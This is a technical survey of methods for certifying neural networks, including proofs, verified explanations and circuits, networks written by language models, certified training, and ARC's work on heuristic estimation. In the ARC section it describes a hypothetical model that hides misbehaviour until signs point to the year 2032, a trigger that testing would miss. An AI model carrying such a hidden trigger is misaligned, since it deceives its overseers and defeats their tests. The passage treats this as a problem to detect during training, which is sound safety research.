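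### Towards networks trained on language

Nobody has yet obtained a useful bound of this kind for a complete network trained on language. One obstacle is the noise that Gross suggested reducing with further training. He told Filan that some of the noise in one computation comes from parts of the network that do useful work elsewhere. Removing that noise would damage the network, so the training would have to arrange those parts in a regular pattern that a short proof can describe. *Evaluating Explanations* lists a paper by Jaburi, Mehta, Noubir and Gross, *Fine-tuning neural networks to match their interpretation*, as forthcoming in 2025, but it does not appear to have come out.

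Another obstacle is that people had to write each proof by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines an automatic method. A *crosscoder* is a program trained to describe a network's activations in many layers at once as a sum of a few features, each ideally corresponding to a recognisable concept. The certificate would list the features present in each text of a dataset. The checker would confirm that the features match the text at the start, then calculate a limit on how far the real activations can drift from the crosscoder's description in each layer. The guarantee would cover only the texts in that dataset.

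The proof is short only if the checker can treat features separately, and ReLU prevents this. If one feature contributes 3 to a neuron's sum and another contributes −2, the neuron outputs 1, whereas applying ReLU to each contribution and adding the results would give 3 + 0 = 3. The researchers' method keeps only the largest contribution to each neuron and counts the rest as possible error.

They tried this on a model with 33 million parameters that writes simple children's stories. With an ordinary crosscoder, the largest feature made up only about 30% of the total size of the contributions to a neuron. Penalising the other contributions during the crosscoder's training raised this to 80%, but also increased the error in describing the activations by about 20%. In the model's second layer, keeping only the largest feature for each neuron preserved 63% of the performance that the full description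 did, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder.

These percentages are measurements, and the proved limits are much weaker. The limits are useful for a single layer of neurons, but over the whole model the errors become too large to guarantee anything useful.

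## Explanations of image classifiers proved over a range of inputs

Compact proofs cover every possible input, which makes them hard to extend to larger networks. A producer can also make a narrower claim, such as that an explanation holds for one photograph and slightly altered copies of it. Existing verifiers can settle many of these narrower claims. Researchers have used them to prove that a set of pixels is enough to determine an image classifier's answer, and that part of the network is enough to compute it.

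### Pixels that determine the answer

Suppose a classifier has three input features, each between 0 and 1, and outputs "yes" if 2x₁ + x₂ + x₃ is more than 1.5 and "no" otherwise. For the input (1, 1, 1), the total is 4, so the output is "yes". As long as x₁ stays at 1, the total is at least 2 whatever the other two features are, so the set {x₁} is *sufficient* for this output. The set {x₂, x₃} is also sufficient, but {x₂} is not, because (0, 1, 0) gives a total of 1.

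Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022), in *VeriX*, define this for any network f and input x. Divide the features into a set A, which stays fixed, and the rest, B. Then A is sufficient if

‖x′<sub>B</sub> − x<sub>B</sub>‖ ≤ ε implies |f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ δ, for every x′ that equals x on A.

For a classifier, δ is 0, so the answer must not change. ε limits how far the free features can move. In the example, ε was 1, which let them take any value. If ε were 0.5, the total could not fall below 2 even with all three features free, and the empty set would be sufficient.

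A sufficient set is *minimal* if leaving out any one feature would make it insufficient. The VeriX program finds such a set by going through the features one at a time. For each feature, it uses a verifier to check whether the classifier's answer could change if that feature varied together with all those already free. If the verifier returns UNSAT, VeriX frees the feature. If the verifier finds an input with a different answer, VeriX keeps the feature fixed and saves that input.

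In the example, x₁ can vary on its own, so VeriX frees it. Freeing x₂ as well would allow (0, 0, 1), for which the answer is "no", so x₂ stays fixed. Freeing x₁ and x₃ would allow (0, 1, 0), so x₃ stays fixed too, and the result is {x₂, x₃}. Had VeriX started with x₂ and x₃, it would have found the smaller set {x₁}. Both sets are minimal, and which one VeriX finds depends on the order in which it tries the features. VeriX therefore begins by changing each feature separately to see how much the network's confidence drops, then tries to free the least influential features first.

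On handwritten digits of 784 pixels, with changes of up to 5%, the average explanation had 181 pixels and took 175 seconds to compute. When the pixels were checked in a random order, the average was 294 pixels. For traffic signs of 1,024 pixels, Wu, Wu and Barrett allowed changes of only 0.5%, and the average explanation had 357 pixels and took 14 minutes. A later version, described in *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024), finds smaller explanations in less time.

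The explanations include some pixels where a person would not look. The explanation for a handwritten 2 includes parts of the black background, apparently because white pixels there could turn the digit into a 0 or a 3. A network that estimates how far a taxiing aircraft is from the centreline relies on both the line and dark ground where the line could have been.

Wu, Wu and Barrett compared VeriX with Anchors, an earlier method that selects whole segments of an image and offers no proof. When they pasted the selected segments onto 1,000 other images, the classifier gave the same answer every time for 37 of 100 digit explanations and 15 of 100 traffic-sign explanations. They report 100% for VeriX, but only for changes of up to 5% or 0.5%. Replacing the whole background is a much larger change, so this comparison favours VeriX.

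### One proof and a list of counterexamples

A regulator would not have to repeat the 784 queries for a digit. A single UNSAT proof in which all the free pixels vary at once shows that the fixed pixels are sufficient for the classification. The proof has to rule out all nine other digits.

To show that the set is minimal, the producer supplies the saved input for each fixed pixel. This input changes only that pixel and pixels that were already free. Since VeriX never fixes a free pixel again, the input remains a valid counterexample at the end. The regulator runs the network on each input and confirms that the answer changes. An average digit takes 181 runs, which need very little computing time. The runs also show that the producer could not have left out several pixels at once, because adding pixels to a sufficient set never makes it insufficient.

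VeriX already returns the counterexamples, but not the UNSAT proof. It uses Marabou, so the producer could get the proof by rerunning the final query with proof production turned on, if Marabou can produce proofs for that network.

VeriX can also run with bound propagation alone, without splitting into cases. On the digits, this cut the average time to 106 seconds but increased the average explanation to 331 pixels. These larger explanations are still sufficient, but VeriX keeps some pixels only because the bounds were too loose to prove they could be left out, and it has no counterexample for those pixels.

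### Explainers proved correct in advance

Some classifiers are simple enough to explain without a verifier. The three-feature example is *monotonic*, meaning that raising a feature never changes its answer from "yes" to "no". *Explanations for Monotonic Classifiers* (2021) presents algorithms for explaining such classifiers. To test whether a set of features can be free, they run the classifier with all of those features at their lowest values, then with all of them at their highest. If both runs give the same answer, so does every input in between. For x₁, the two inputs are (0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 1), and both give "yes".

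Hurault and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Certified Logic-Based Explainable AI*, proved these algorithms correct in Coq, a proof assistant like Lean, and extracted a working program from the proof. They also proved that the algorithms work for a larger family, called stable classifiers. Their theorem covers every explanation the program produces, so a regulator who trusts Coq and its extraction mechanism doesn't need a separate certificate for each one. But the theorem assumes that the classifier belongs to the right family, which someone has to establish first.

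An input can have several minimal explanations, as the example does. In *Certified Enumeration of AI Explanations*, Contet, Defourné and Hurault (2025) therefore turn to listing them, again focusing on monotonic classifiers. The survey *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024) leaves wider certification of explanations to future research.

Image classifiers are generally not monotonic, and neither is the two-neuron network from the first section. If b is 0.5 and a rises from 0 to 1, the network's output falls to 0 and then rises again. Directly proving an explainer correct for such networks would mean proving a whole verifier correct. It would be easier to prove the correctness of a short program that accepts an explanation only after checking its UNSAT proof and counterexamples. The Imandra checker could verify the UNSAT proof.

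### Running a circuit beside the whole network

A *circuit* is a part of a network, such as a few of its neurons, that supposedly carries out some behaviour. Researchers usually test a circuit by ablation, setting the output of every other part to 0 or to its average over some training images, and trying the result on examples. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a verifier instead. Let f<sub>G</sub> be the network and f<sub>C</sub> the circuit with fixed values for the removed parts. They agree over a region Z of inputs, with tolerance δ, if

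‖f<sub>C</sub>(z) − f<sub>G</sub>(z)‖ ≤ δ for every z in Z.

One circuit in the two-neuron network, where y = h₁ + 0.9h₂, keeps h₁ and sets h₂ to 0. If a and b each change by up to 0.1 from a = 0.7 and b = 0.2, a stays larger than b, so h₂ is already 0 and the circuit's output exactly matches the network's. The outputs don't match for all inputs. At a = 0 and b = 1, the circuit gives 0 and the network gives 0.9.

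To check that a circuit agrees with the network, Hadad and colleagues join the network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network. Both halves receive the same input, and the verifier checks whether their outputs can differ by more than δ. Their intermediate values don't have to match, unlike in the simulation relations used for compilers. The joined network is harder to verify than the original, partly because the bounds on identical neurons in the two halves may not cancel.

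Such a query used to be awkward to write because VNN-LIB, the verifiers' standard language, could describe only one network at a time. Ladner and colleagues report that version 2.0, released in 2026, allows several. A producer could therefore name the network and the circuit separately in a specification, which would make it easier for a regulator to see what the certificate is about.

### Removed parts that can still vary

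Setting a removed part to 0 may give it a value it never takes when the network runs. Hadad and colleagues therefore define a second guarantee. The circuit's output on a given image must stay within δ of the network's output when the removed parts take any combination of values that some input in a region produces.

The joined network for this query has two inputs. The first is the image, which goes to the circuit. The second varies over the region and goes to a full copy of the network, which supplies the values of the removed parts. A version with three branches tests both guarantees together.

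This guarantee is weak if the region is small, because the values of the removed parts stay close to their usual values. Suppose we remove both neurons from the two-neuron network and let a and b vary by up to 0.01 around 0.7 and 0.2. The removed h₁ then lies between 0.48 and 0.52, and h₂ is 0. The output is within 0.02 of the correct 0.5, so a circuit with no neurons passes at a tolerance of 0.1. In one of Hadad and colleagues' runs, the search returned an empty circuit, which they excluded from the results.

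### How small a circuit can be

A sufficient set of pixels stays sufficient when pixels are added, but a circuit can stop giving the right output when it gains neurons. Hadad and colleagues give an example with one input x between 0 and 1 and three parts: v₁ = max(0, x), v₂ = max(0, x) and v₃ = x. The output is v₁ − v₂ + v₃, which equals x. Setting any one part to 0 gives a wrong output, so a search that removes one part at a time keeps all three, even though removing v₁ and v₂ together would leave the output unchanged.

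A circuit is *locally minimal* if removing any single part breaks the agreement, and *subset-minimal* if removing any group of parts breaks it. *Cardinal minimality*, the strongest property, means that no valid circuit has fewer parts. The full circuit in this example is only locally minimal.

Removing parts one at a time reaches a subset-minimal circuit if adding parts can never break the agreement. Hadad and colleagues proved that adding parts can never break it when the circuit has to meet both guarantees and two other conditions hold. The region for the removed parts must contain the region for the inputs, and values that different parts take on different inputs must also be able to occur together on a single input. The second condition is demanding, and even the two-neuron network fails it because its neurons are never active together.

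To look for the smallest circuit, Hadad and colleagues use *blocking sets*, groups of parts whose joint removal breaks the agreement. If adding parts to a valid circuit never makes it invalid, every valid circuit must contain at least one member of each blocking set. The same reasoning applies to the three-feature classifier. Freeing x₁ and x₂ can change its answer, and so can freeing x₁ and x₃. The smallest set that contains a member of each pair is {x₁}. This set is sufficient, so it is the smallest explanation.

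For a digit network with 34 neurons, testing every group of up to three takes as many as 6,579 queries per image. The results give a lower limit on the circuit's size, assuming again that adding parts does no harm. In some runs, the one-at-a-time search had already found a circuit of that size.

### Circuits for digits, photographs, signs and taxiways

Hadad and colleagues used α,β-CROWN to find circuits in four small networks. The circuits were made of single neurons in the digit network and of filters in the other three. A filter is a group of neurons that detect the same pattern across an image. Each circuit had to match the network on three images at once, or on slightly altered versions of them. For comparison, a sampling-based search removed neurons or filters in the same order but tested the circuit only on the three unaltered images.

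| | Digits | Photographs (CIFAR-10) | Traffic signs | Taxiways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts in the network | 34 | 72 | 48 | 8 |
| Largest change to each input value | 0.01 | 0.015 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| Average parts kept, sampling | 12.6 | 16.5 | 28.9 | 5.8 |
| Sampled circuits that agree over the region | 19.2% | 46.5% | 27.6% | 9.5% |
| Average parts kept, verified | 15.8 | 19.2 | 29.6 | 6.8 |
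| Average time, verified | 10 min | 50 min | 17 min | 3 min |

The sampling search took less than a second. All the verified circuits agree over the region because the search removed a part only after a proof that the agreement would hold without it. It is more informative that the guarantee usually required only one to three additional parts. The low percentages for sampling are partly due to a weak baseline. A search that also tried a few hundred altered images might have done much better, but it still would not have proved agreement over the region.

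A circuit can also pass these tests even if it gives the highest score to a class other than the correct one. For the three classifiers, the query compares only the score of the correct class, with a tolerance of 2 for digits and photographs and 5 for traffic signs. When Hadad and colleagues limited the difference in all ten digit scores to 4, the average verified circuit kept 28 of the 34 neurons.

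In a separate test, between 38% and 58% of the circuits found by setting removed parts to 0 met the second guarantee, depending on the network. When removed parts were set to average values instead, the range was 33% to 63%. These figures exclude checks that ran out of time, including 31% of the checks for the photographs. Verified circuits for the photographs kept 66 of 72 filters and took an hour and a half each.

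### Certifying a circuit

The evidence for a circuit would again be an UNSAT proof, this time about the joined network, and a counterexample for each part the circuit keeps. But the counterexamples found during the search may not work for the final circuit, because each one refuted a larger circuit and later removals change what the circuit computes. For each kept part, the producer would have to search again for an input that refutes the final circuit without that part. If a query runs out of time, that part has no counterexample and the claim of minimality is incomplete.

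For a photograph circuit with 19 filters, 19 counterexamples would establish local minimality, meaning that no single filter can be removed. Showing directly that no group of filters can be removed would take a counterexample for each of the 524,287 possible non-empty groups. Proving that adding parts never breaks the agreement would make this unnecessary, but nobody has a general method for doing so.

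α,β-CROWN exports counterexamples but, in the competition's format, no UNSAT proofs. TorchLean can replay some of its bounds, and a joined network is built from the same operations as an ordinary one, so that may be a way to obtain the missing half. A regulator would also have to check that the joined network really contains the original network and the proposed circuit.

### Larger regions and longer explanations

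Both kinds of explanation apply only near particular images. Widening the region makes them longer, and an engineer learns very little from an explanation that includes almost the whole network. With changes of up to 0.05 instead of 0.01, the average verified digit circuit grew from 16 of the 34 neurons to 29, and the search took 28 minutes. The taxiway circuits kept nearly all eight filters even with changes of up to 0.01.

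Shrinking the region can instead leave the explanation empty. For one handwritten 0, VeriX found that no pixel had to stay fixed when changes were limited to 1%. The classifier was robust to all such changes, so the explanation gave no reason for its answer. Wu, Wu and Barrett suggest a map showing how much change each pixel tolerates, so that users can choose the limit.

Even a short explanation needs interpreting, because a list of 19 filters identifies where a computation happens but not what it does. In one circuit for a photograph of a bird, the verified search kept a filter that the sampling search dropped. This filter responded strongly to the area below the bird, where most of the alteration was. Hadad and colleagues suggest that it may help stabilise the circuit, but this is a guess based on looking at the activations, and the proof does not cover it.

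The number of queries limits both methods, since each method needs at least one query per pixel or part. VeriX takes about a hundredth of a second to answer a single query about a small digit network, but it took three and a half hours to produce a full explanation for a small convolutional traffic-sign network. For a traffic-sign network with 106,416 ReLU neurons, it needed nearly two and a half hours per image even with bound propagation alone. Faster verifiers help somewhat. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cuts average verification time by 17–30% by skipping unnecessary steps in branch and bound. Even with a 30% cut, the three-and-a-half-hour explanation would still take about two and a half hours.

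## Networks written so that they can be certified

Verifiers and interpretability researchers usually start with a network trained without proof in mind. A producer can instead choose weights that make the proof easy. In *Spec2Weights*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) examined 15 small networks that a language model had written rather than trained.

The language model receives a task in plain language, such as the rule for valid card numbers, along with the layout of a network. It then writes a short Python program that sets every weight. The program uses no training data, and the weights are not trained afterward. The language model can make mistakes, so it is an untrusted producer. The checker reads only the weights.

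### Sums that never round

The certificates hold for the 32-bit arithmetic that the networks run in, where many other proofs fail. The 32-bit format can exactly represent every whole number up to 16,777,216 (2<sup>24</sup>) and, within wide limits, any of those numbers divided by a power of two.

Suppose all the inputs and weights of a layer are short binary fractions, such as 3/4 and 5/16. Their product is 15/64, so it lies on a grid with steps of 1/64. For each neuron, add up the sizes of all its terms, ignoring their signs and counting in grid steps:

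M = |w₁x₁| + |w₂x₂| + ⋯ + |b|,

where b is the neuron's constant. The *float-safety theorem* states that if M is at most 2<sup>24</sup> for every neuron and every input in some set, the 32-bit network gives exactly the same results on that set as exact arithmetic would.

This holds because every partial sum is a whole number of steps and is no larger than M, however the computer groups the terms. The 32-bit format can represent all such numbers, so no rounding occurs. ReLU doesn't round either, so the next layer also starts from numbers on a grid. The earlier neuron that added 16,777,216, 1 and −16,777,216 gave different answers in different orders because its M is about twice the limit.

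If a network meets this condition, running it on every input is a proof, because its answers can't change on a machine that adds in a different order. All arithmetic must use at least 32 bits and round to the nearest representable number. This excludes some fast convolution methods and the 16-bit formats common on graphics processors.

The two-neuron network from the first section fails the condition. If a and b are multiples of 1/256, the stored version of 0.9 needs a grid so fine that M reaches about 1.9 billion. A producer free to choose the weights could use 15/16 instead. The grid steps are then 1/4,096, M is at most 4,096, and the error is at most 1/16, within the permitted 0.1. Running the network on all 66,049 pairs of inputs would prove the claim for those inputs.

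Some rules need weights such as 0.01, which cannot be written exactly in binary. For these networks, Bhattacharjee and colleagues bound the rounding error layer by layer. Their network for Roman numerals has a total error of at most 0.0088. Its output is rounded to the nearest whole number, so only an error of 0.5 or more could change the answer.

### Ten thousand trillion card numbers

Card numbers contain a Luhn checksum, which catches typing errors. The check doubles every other digit, starting with the first of the 16, and if a result has two digits, it adds them together. The card number is valid if the 16 resulting digits add up to a multiple of 10. In a four-digit version, 5926 is valid because the 5 becomes 10 and then 1, the 2 becomes 4, and 1 + 9 + 4 + 6 = 20.

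The network has 160 inputs, one for each digit in each place. The neurons it uses all receive the same total s and differ only in their constants. Three such neurons are enough to pick out one value of s. For example,

max(0, s − 19) − 2 max(0, s − 20) + max(0, s − 21)

is 1 when s is 20 and 0 for every other whole number. Adding up expressions like this for 0, 10, 20 and so on gives 1 for valid numbers and 0 for all others.

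Testing all 10<sup>16</sup> strings of 16 digits would take more than 300 years at a million per second. The checker instead works through the digit positions one at a time and lists the states the network can reach. A state consists of the neurons' sums so far and the remainder the true rule gives. After one digit there are 10 states. After two there are only 19, because many of the 100 pairs have the same total. After all 16 there are 145, one for each total from 0 to 144.

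The checker then runs the rest of the network on those 145 states. A wrong weight would lead to different states, and the checker would find any that produce a wrong answer. The whole check takes 0.11 seconds. The largest M is 44,405, so the result also holds in 32-bit arithmetic.

Training did not find this solution. After 10.24 million examples, networks with the same layout did no better than chance at telling valid numbers from invalid ones, probably because any 15 of the 16 digits give no information about whether a number is valid, so there is no partial pattern to learn first. Training succeeded on some of the other tasks, including checking completed Sudoku grids.

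### A network that covers maps of every size

Another network finds the shortest distance from a starting point to every other point on a map, where each road has a whole-number length from 1 to 5. Each point stores a closeness, which is 4,096 minus its distance. The starting point begins with 4,096 and all others with 0. In every round, each point's closeness becomes the largest of its current value and each neighbour's closeness minus the length of the road between them.

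Suppose the road from A to B has length 3, the road from B to C has length 1, and the road from A to C has length 5. The first round, starting from A, gives B a closeness of 4,093 and C a closeness of 4,091. In the second round, the shorter route through B raises C's closeness to 4,092, which means a distance of 4.

The checker only has to confirm that the network's update picks the larger of two numbers for all 16.8 million pairs that can occur. Provided the number of rounds is at least the number of points minus one, a proof by induction over the rounds then covers all maps, which are too many to check one by one.

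The proof also shows where the network stops working. Closeness can't fall below 0, so any distance above 4,096 comes out as 4,096. On a line of roads of length 5, the first wrong answer should be at the 820th point, whose distance is 4,100. With roads of length 1, it should be at the 4,097th. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recorded both predictions before testing them, and both were right. Ordinary tests on maps of up to 200 points had found no errors.

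### Twelve of fifteen

The checkers use several methods, depending on the network:

| Task | Weights | Inputs covered | Method | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit arithmetic | 8,840 | 327,680 | run every input | 4.5 s |
| Card numbers | 31,298 | 10<sup>16</sup> | track reachable states | 0.1 s |
| Checking Sudoku grids | 177,878 | 9<sup>81</sup> | compare weights with a pattern proved correct | under 1 s |
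| Detecting check in chess | 194,618 | boards with one white king and the kings apart | automatic solver (Z3) | 63 s |
| Finding genes | 6,889 | DNA of any length | track reachable states | under 1 s |
| Shortest paths | 177 | maps of any size | check one update, then induction | 2 s |

Of the 15 networks, 12 are provably exact on all the inputs they are meant for. One of the 12, which gives the day of the week, first needed a correction because the language model had written one constant as 4 instead of 5, which made every answer wrong by a day. A network for income tax is provably within $1.90 of the right amount. The remaining two decode noisy signals and detect motion, tasks that have no exact answer.

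These 15 may include well-known constructions, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues also generated 30 new specifications with random numbers in them. The AI model Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a network for each but could not run it, and only the first submission counted. The checkers proved 25 of the 30 exact. The other five networks computed tax schedules, and their errors were at most 11 cents in a test of every whole-dollar amount up to two million. That test used one order of addition, and only one of the five was proved to stay within a dollar of the correct tax for every order. When the researchers accepted tax networks with errors of up to a dollar in the whole-dollar test, Claude passed all 30. Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller open-weight model, passed 23, or 25 when it could think for longer and run its code.

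Checking the proofs also caught errors that testing missed. The researchers changed single weights in four of the networks, and 567 of these changes made a network inexact. The checkers caught all 567, but tests on 20,000 random inputs missed 42. Most of these were in a network that routes internet traffic, where one wrong weight may affect only a small share of the addresses.

Verifying ReLU networks is hard in general, even when every weight is −1, 0 or 1, so whole-number weights don't by themselves explain why these networks can be verified quickly. The written networks also have few reachable states and a structure that suits a short proof. But people had to choose a suitable method for each kind of network. The checkers are ordinary Python programs with no machine-checked proof of correctness, so they are part of the trusted base, as is Z3 for the chess network.

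### Wrong answers without a warning

A network of this kind gives wrong answers outside its certified conditions, with no sign of error. The calendar network gives a weekday for 31 February. The Sudoku network classifies an incomplete grid as invalid, and the chess network may report a check that doesn't exist if the board has two white kings. In 16-bit arithmetic, the shortest-path network gives wrong answers starting with the first road of length 5, because the format can't represent 4,091.

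Whoever deploys the network therefore has to deploy a guard with it. The guard is usually a simple test that, for example, rejects impossible dates or flags any distance of exactly 4,096. No guard can detect a wrong specification. For example, if the language model receives last year's tax rates, the checker will certify a network that computes tax at those rates.

### Training for tight bounds

Nobody can write the weights of a network that recognises photographs, because nobody has a rule for recognising them to give the language model. But training can favour weights that are easy to verify. Two networks can compute the same function and differ greatly in how easy they are to verify, as the rewritten networks in the ReluSplitter benchmark show.

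*Certified training* favours weights that keep the bounds tight. For each training image, the program computes an interval that contains each class's score under every permitted change to the image. It then adjusts the weights to raise the bottom of the right class's interval above the top of every other class's. Surprisingly, training with tighter bounds than intervals gives worse networks, perhaps because they make the training objective harder to optimise.

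Training on intervals alone is too conservative, so recent methods combine it with *adversarial training*, which searches for altered images that the network misclassifies and trains on those. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) uses a "teacher" network trained only adversarially to guide a second network with the same layout, which is also trained on intervals. The combined objective is not a valid bound, but this doesn't affect soundness, because α,β-CROWN verifies the finished network.

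| Images | Largest change | Teacher's accuracy | Second network's accuracy | Provably right despite any such change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.1 | 99.5% | 99.3% | 98.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 88.7% | 79.2% | 65.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 73.6% | 53.7% | 35.8% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 46.8% | 40.1% | 28.2% |

The accuracies are for unaltered images. The teachers also resist most attacks, but α,β-CROWN could not prove robustness within 1,000 seconds for any of the ten images tried on each teacher. On CIFAR-10, making robustness provable lowers accuracy by 9 percentage points for the smaller changes and 20 for the larger ones. A certificate for such a network covers only small regions around particular images, while the one for card numbers covers every possible input.

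### Recovering a program from a trained network

A third approach lets training find the algorithm and then extracts it as a program, which is easier to check. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, automated this for small networks that read a list one item at a time and update an internal state. One of them had learned to add binary numbers. Its states formed four tight clusters, which matched the four combinations of an output bit and a carry bit. The method replaced each cluster with its two bits, tabulated how the bits changed, and searched for a short formula that fitted the table. For each pair of bits s and t, the result was equivalent to:

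```
output = carry xor s xor t
carry  = (carry + s + t) > 1
```

This is the method of addition taught in schools. The extraction worked on 32 of 62 tasks. It failed when the states were too noisy to separate or when the network stored information as continuous values.

The researchers then translated the addition program into Dafny, a language with built-in proof tools, added the necessary annotations by hand, and proved that the program correctly adds any two 10-bit numbers. The proof applies to the program, but only tests connect the program to the network, whose states might leave their clusters on an untested input. Running the network on all of the roughly one million pairs of 10-bit numbers would check it on every input the proof covers.

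Later work has extended both halves of the method, extracting programs from networks and proving properties of programs, but has not connected them by a proof. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, extract programs from small transformers. They count an extraction as faithful if the program and the network agree on at least 90% of test inputs. Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs*, automatically prove properties of programs in a related language, but they learn those programs from examples rather than from a network's weights.

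In *Learning Programs as Neural Networks for Generalization and Reuse*, Hara and Watanabe (2026) design networks so that formulas can be extracted from them, and prove that the formulas match the networks. The networks learn relations in families and graphs from examples. One learned to recognise whether a person has a father. The checker computes intervals from the network's weights and finds that the final score is about −8.4 for anyone without a father in the data and about 15.4 for anyone with one. The score is therefore positive exactly when the formula "there is a y who is x's father" is true. A second proof shows that the extracted formula is equivalent to the intended one for families of any size.

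This succeeded in 74 of 100 attempts on the main tasks and 22 of 40 on additional tasks. For the relation "sister", six of ten networks made no mistakes in testing, but the proof succeeded for only one. The proofs assume exact arithmetic on real numbers, so rounding could still cause errors.

### When a network is worth writing

Someone who already has a correct program may have no reason to use a network. The rule for card numbers takes a few lines of Python, which a person can read in a minute, while the network has 31,298 weights. Bhattacharjee and colleagues accept that the program is simpler for a stand-alone rule. They see a use for written networks where the product has to be a network anyway, such as on a chip with a fixed design for running networks.

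The written network could also be part of a model that combines learned and exact parts. For example, a trained network could read the digits from a photograph of a card and pass them to the written one. The certificate would cover only the written network, which would still catch any single misread digit, because changing one digit of a valid number always makes it invalid.

Written networks can also serve as test cases for interpretability methods. Researchers seldom know which algorithm a trained network uses, so they can't easily tell whether an explanation of it is right. With a written network, they can compare the explanation with the program that set the weights. But none of the certified networks is a transformer, so researchers can't yet use them to test methods designed for language models.

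## Estimating a network's behaviour when proof is out of reach

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is trying to replace proofs about large networks with estimates, because a proof has to allow for the worst way small errors could add up. ARC wants to deduce these estimates from the weights, as in a proof, but accepts that they may be wrong.

### Presuming independence

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) describes the basic step. If we know the probabilities of two events but nothing about how they are related, we multiply the probabilities to estimate how often both happen. We revise the estimate if someone later points out a connection.

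Mathematicians reason this way about prime numbers. Among the numbers up to a large N, about one in ln N is prime. If x being prime and x + 2 being prime were independent events, there would be about N/(ln N)<sup>2</sup> pairs of primes that differ by 2. Accounting for known dependencies between the two events raises this estimate by about 30%. Without that correction, assuming independence also predicts about as many pairs that differ by 1, but the only such pair is 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even.

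A small example from ARC's *Competing with sampling*, published in 2025, has three inputs, each equally likely to be true or false. A circuit outputs 1 if

(x₁ and x₂) and (x₂ and x₃)

is true. Each bracket is true with probability 1/4, so presuming independence gives 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. The right answer is 1/8, because all three inputs must be true. The estimate is too low because both brackets contain x₂. Once someone points this out, we can correct it: if the first bracket is true, x₂ is true, so the second bracket depends only on x₃ and has probability 1/2.

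A proof that used only the probabilities of the two brackets could show that the answer lies between 0 and 1/4. That range is correct, unlike the estimate of 1/16, but it is less precise. To narrow the range, a proof has to rule out other connections between the brackets, whereas an estimate only has to include the connections someone has noticed.

Christiano and colleagues call a program that reasons like this a *heuristic estimator*. Unlike a proof checker, which gives no verdict until it receives a valid proof, it always returns a best guess. It can also take several arguments at once, because a new one may overturn an old one. It should accept proofs as arguments too, so that a proof that a quantity is at least 0 prevents any estimate below 0. The 2022 paper lists six such properties, and Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator that had them all. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues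 (2024) argue in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* that an estimator should also be unable to predict its own errors, since if it could predict that its estimate was probably 5 too low, it should already have added 5.

### Three conditions, each one in a million

ARC wants such estimates mainly because a network may do something catastrophic too rarely for testing to reveal it. *Competing with sampling* gives an example in which a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with probability one in a million, so the probability of all three is 10<sup>−18</sup>. Testers would need about 10<sup>18</sup> random inputs to see one catastrophe, which would take more than 30,000 years at a million inputs per second.

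Someone who knew about the three conditions could measure the probability of each one separately and multiply the results. ARC estimates that this would take roughly three million samples in total. But a one-in-a-million event occurs only once on average in a million samples, so a reliable estimate would take at least a few million samples for each condition.

This works only if the conditions are independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. A proof that used only the three separate probabilities could not guarantee a probability below one in a million.

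In *Low probability estimation*, a talk about ARC's work, Hilton (2025) describes a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. Testers may struggle to write documents that convincingly appear to come from 2032. But an algorithm that reads the weights might find three neurons that each respond to a different sign of the date, such as the president's name, and work out that the model misbehaves when all three are active. Randomised documents might almost never activate all three at once.

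In the real 2032, the three signs would appear together, so the estimate for randomised documents would not predict how the model behaves then. The estimate is meant for use in training. The developer could train the model to lower the estimated probability without ever finding a document that triggers the behaviour.

### Matching random sampling

ARC's central conjecture, the *matching sampling principle*, sets a standard for these estimates. To estimate a network's average output by sampling, we run it on N random inputs and take the average. The expected squared error is V/N, where V is the variance of the output. According to the principle, every network design has an estimator that does at least as well in about the same time, provided it receives suitable *advice* about the particular network:

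(estimate − true average)<sup>2</sup> ≤ V/N.

The advice can be about as long as the network's list of weights. ARC doesn't expect people to understand it.

The estimator must also be *mechanistic*. ARC has no formal definition of this word, but the main rule is that the estimator may never assume that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose a network has 2<sup>n</sup> possible inputs, a rough argument suggests that its average output is 0, and it outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator would give 100/2<sup>n</sup>, unless the advice contained a reason to expect a 1 on other inputs.

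Another of ARC's examples shows how advice could overcome this disadvantage. A circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 on 49% of inputs, and it takes about 10,000 random samples to distinguish this from 50%. If the estimator is advised that only the first ten bits affect the output, it can try all 1,024 combinations of those bits and get the exact answer.

The principle as stated so far has a loophole, because the advice could contain the answer. ARC's full version therefore gives the network a second input, which selects one of many related questions. The same advice has to help with a randomly chosen question and is too short to list all the answers.

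An estimator that only matched sampling would be too inaccurate for very rare events. For an event with probability p, V is about p, so the principle allows a typical error of √(p/N). With p = 10<sup>−18</sup> and a million runs, the typical error is 10<sup>−12</sup>, a million times p. ARC hopes that an estimator that matches sampling on every network would do far better on trained ones, which have more structure to exploit.

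### What advice doesn't guarantee

Like a certificate, advice comes with the weights and makes it easier to establish something about the network. But wrong advice can push an estimate in either direction, so it can make a dangerous network look safe. In the sub-cubic proof about the four-number transformer, by contrast, a wrong entry in the producer's table could only lower the guaranteed accuracy.

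ARC doesn't require the estimator to check the advice. *Competing with sampling* illustrates why with a training procedure that tries many random sets of weights and keeps one whose average output is unusually high. The advice can include the fact that the weights were chosen this way, but there may be no short evidence for the high average. Giving the estimator enough time to check the advice would multiply its running time by the size of the network (a trillion, for a model with a trillion parameters), which ARC considers impractical.

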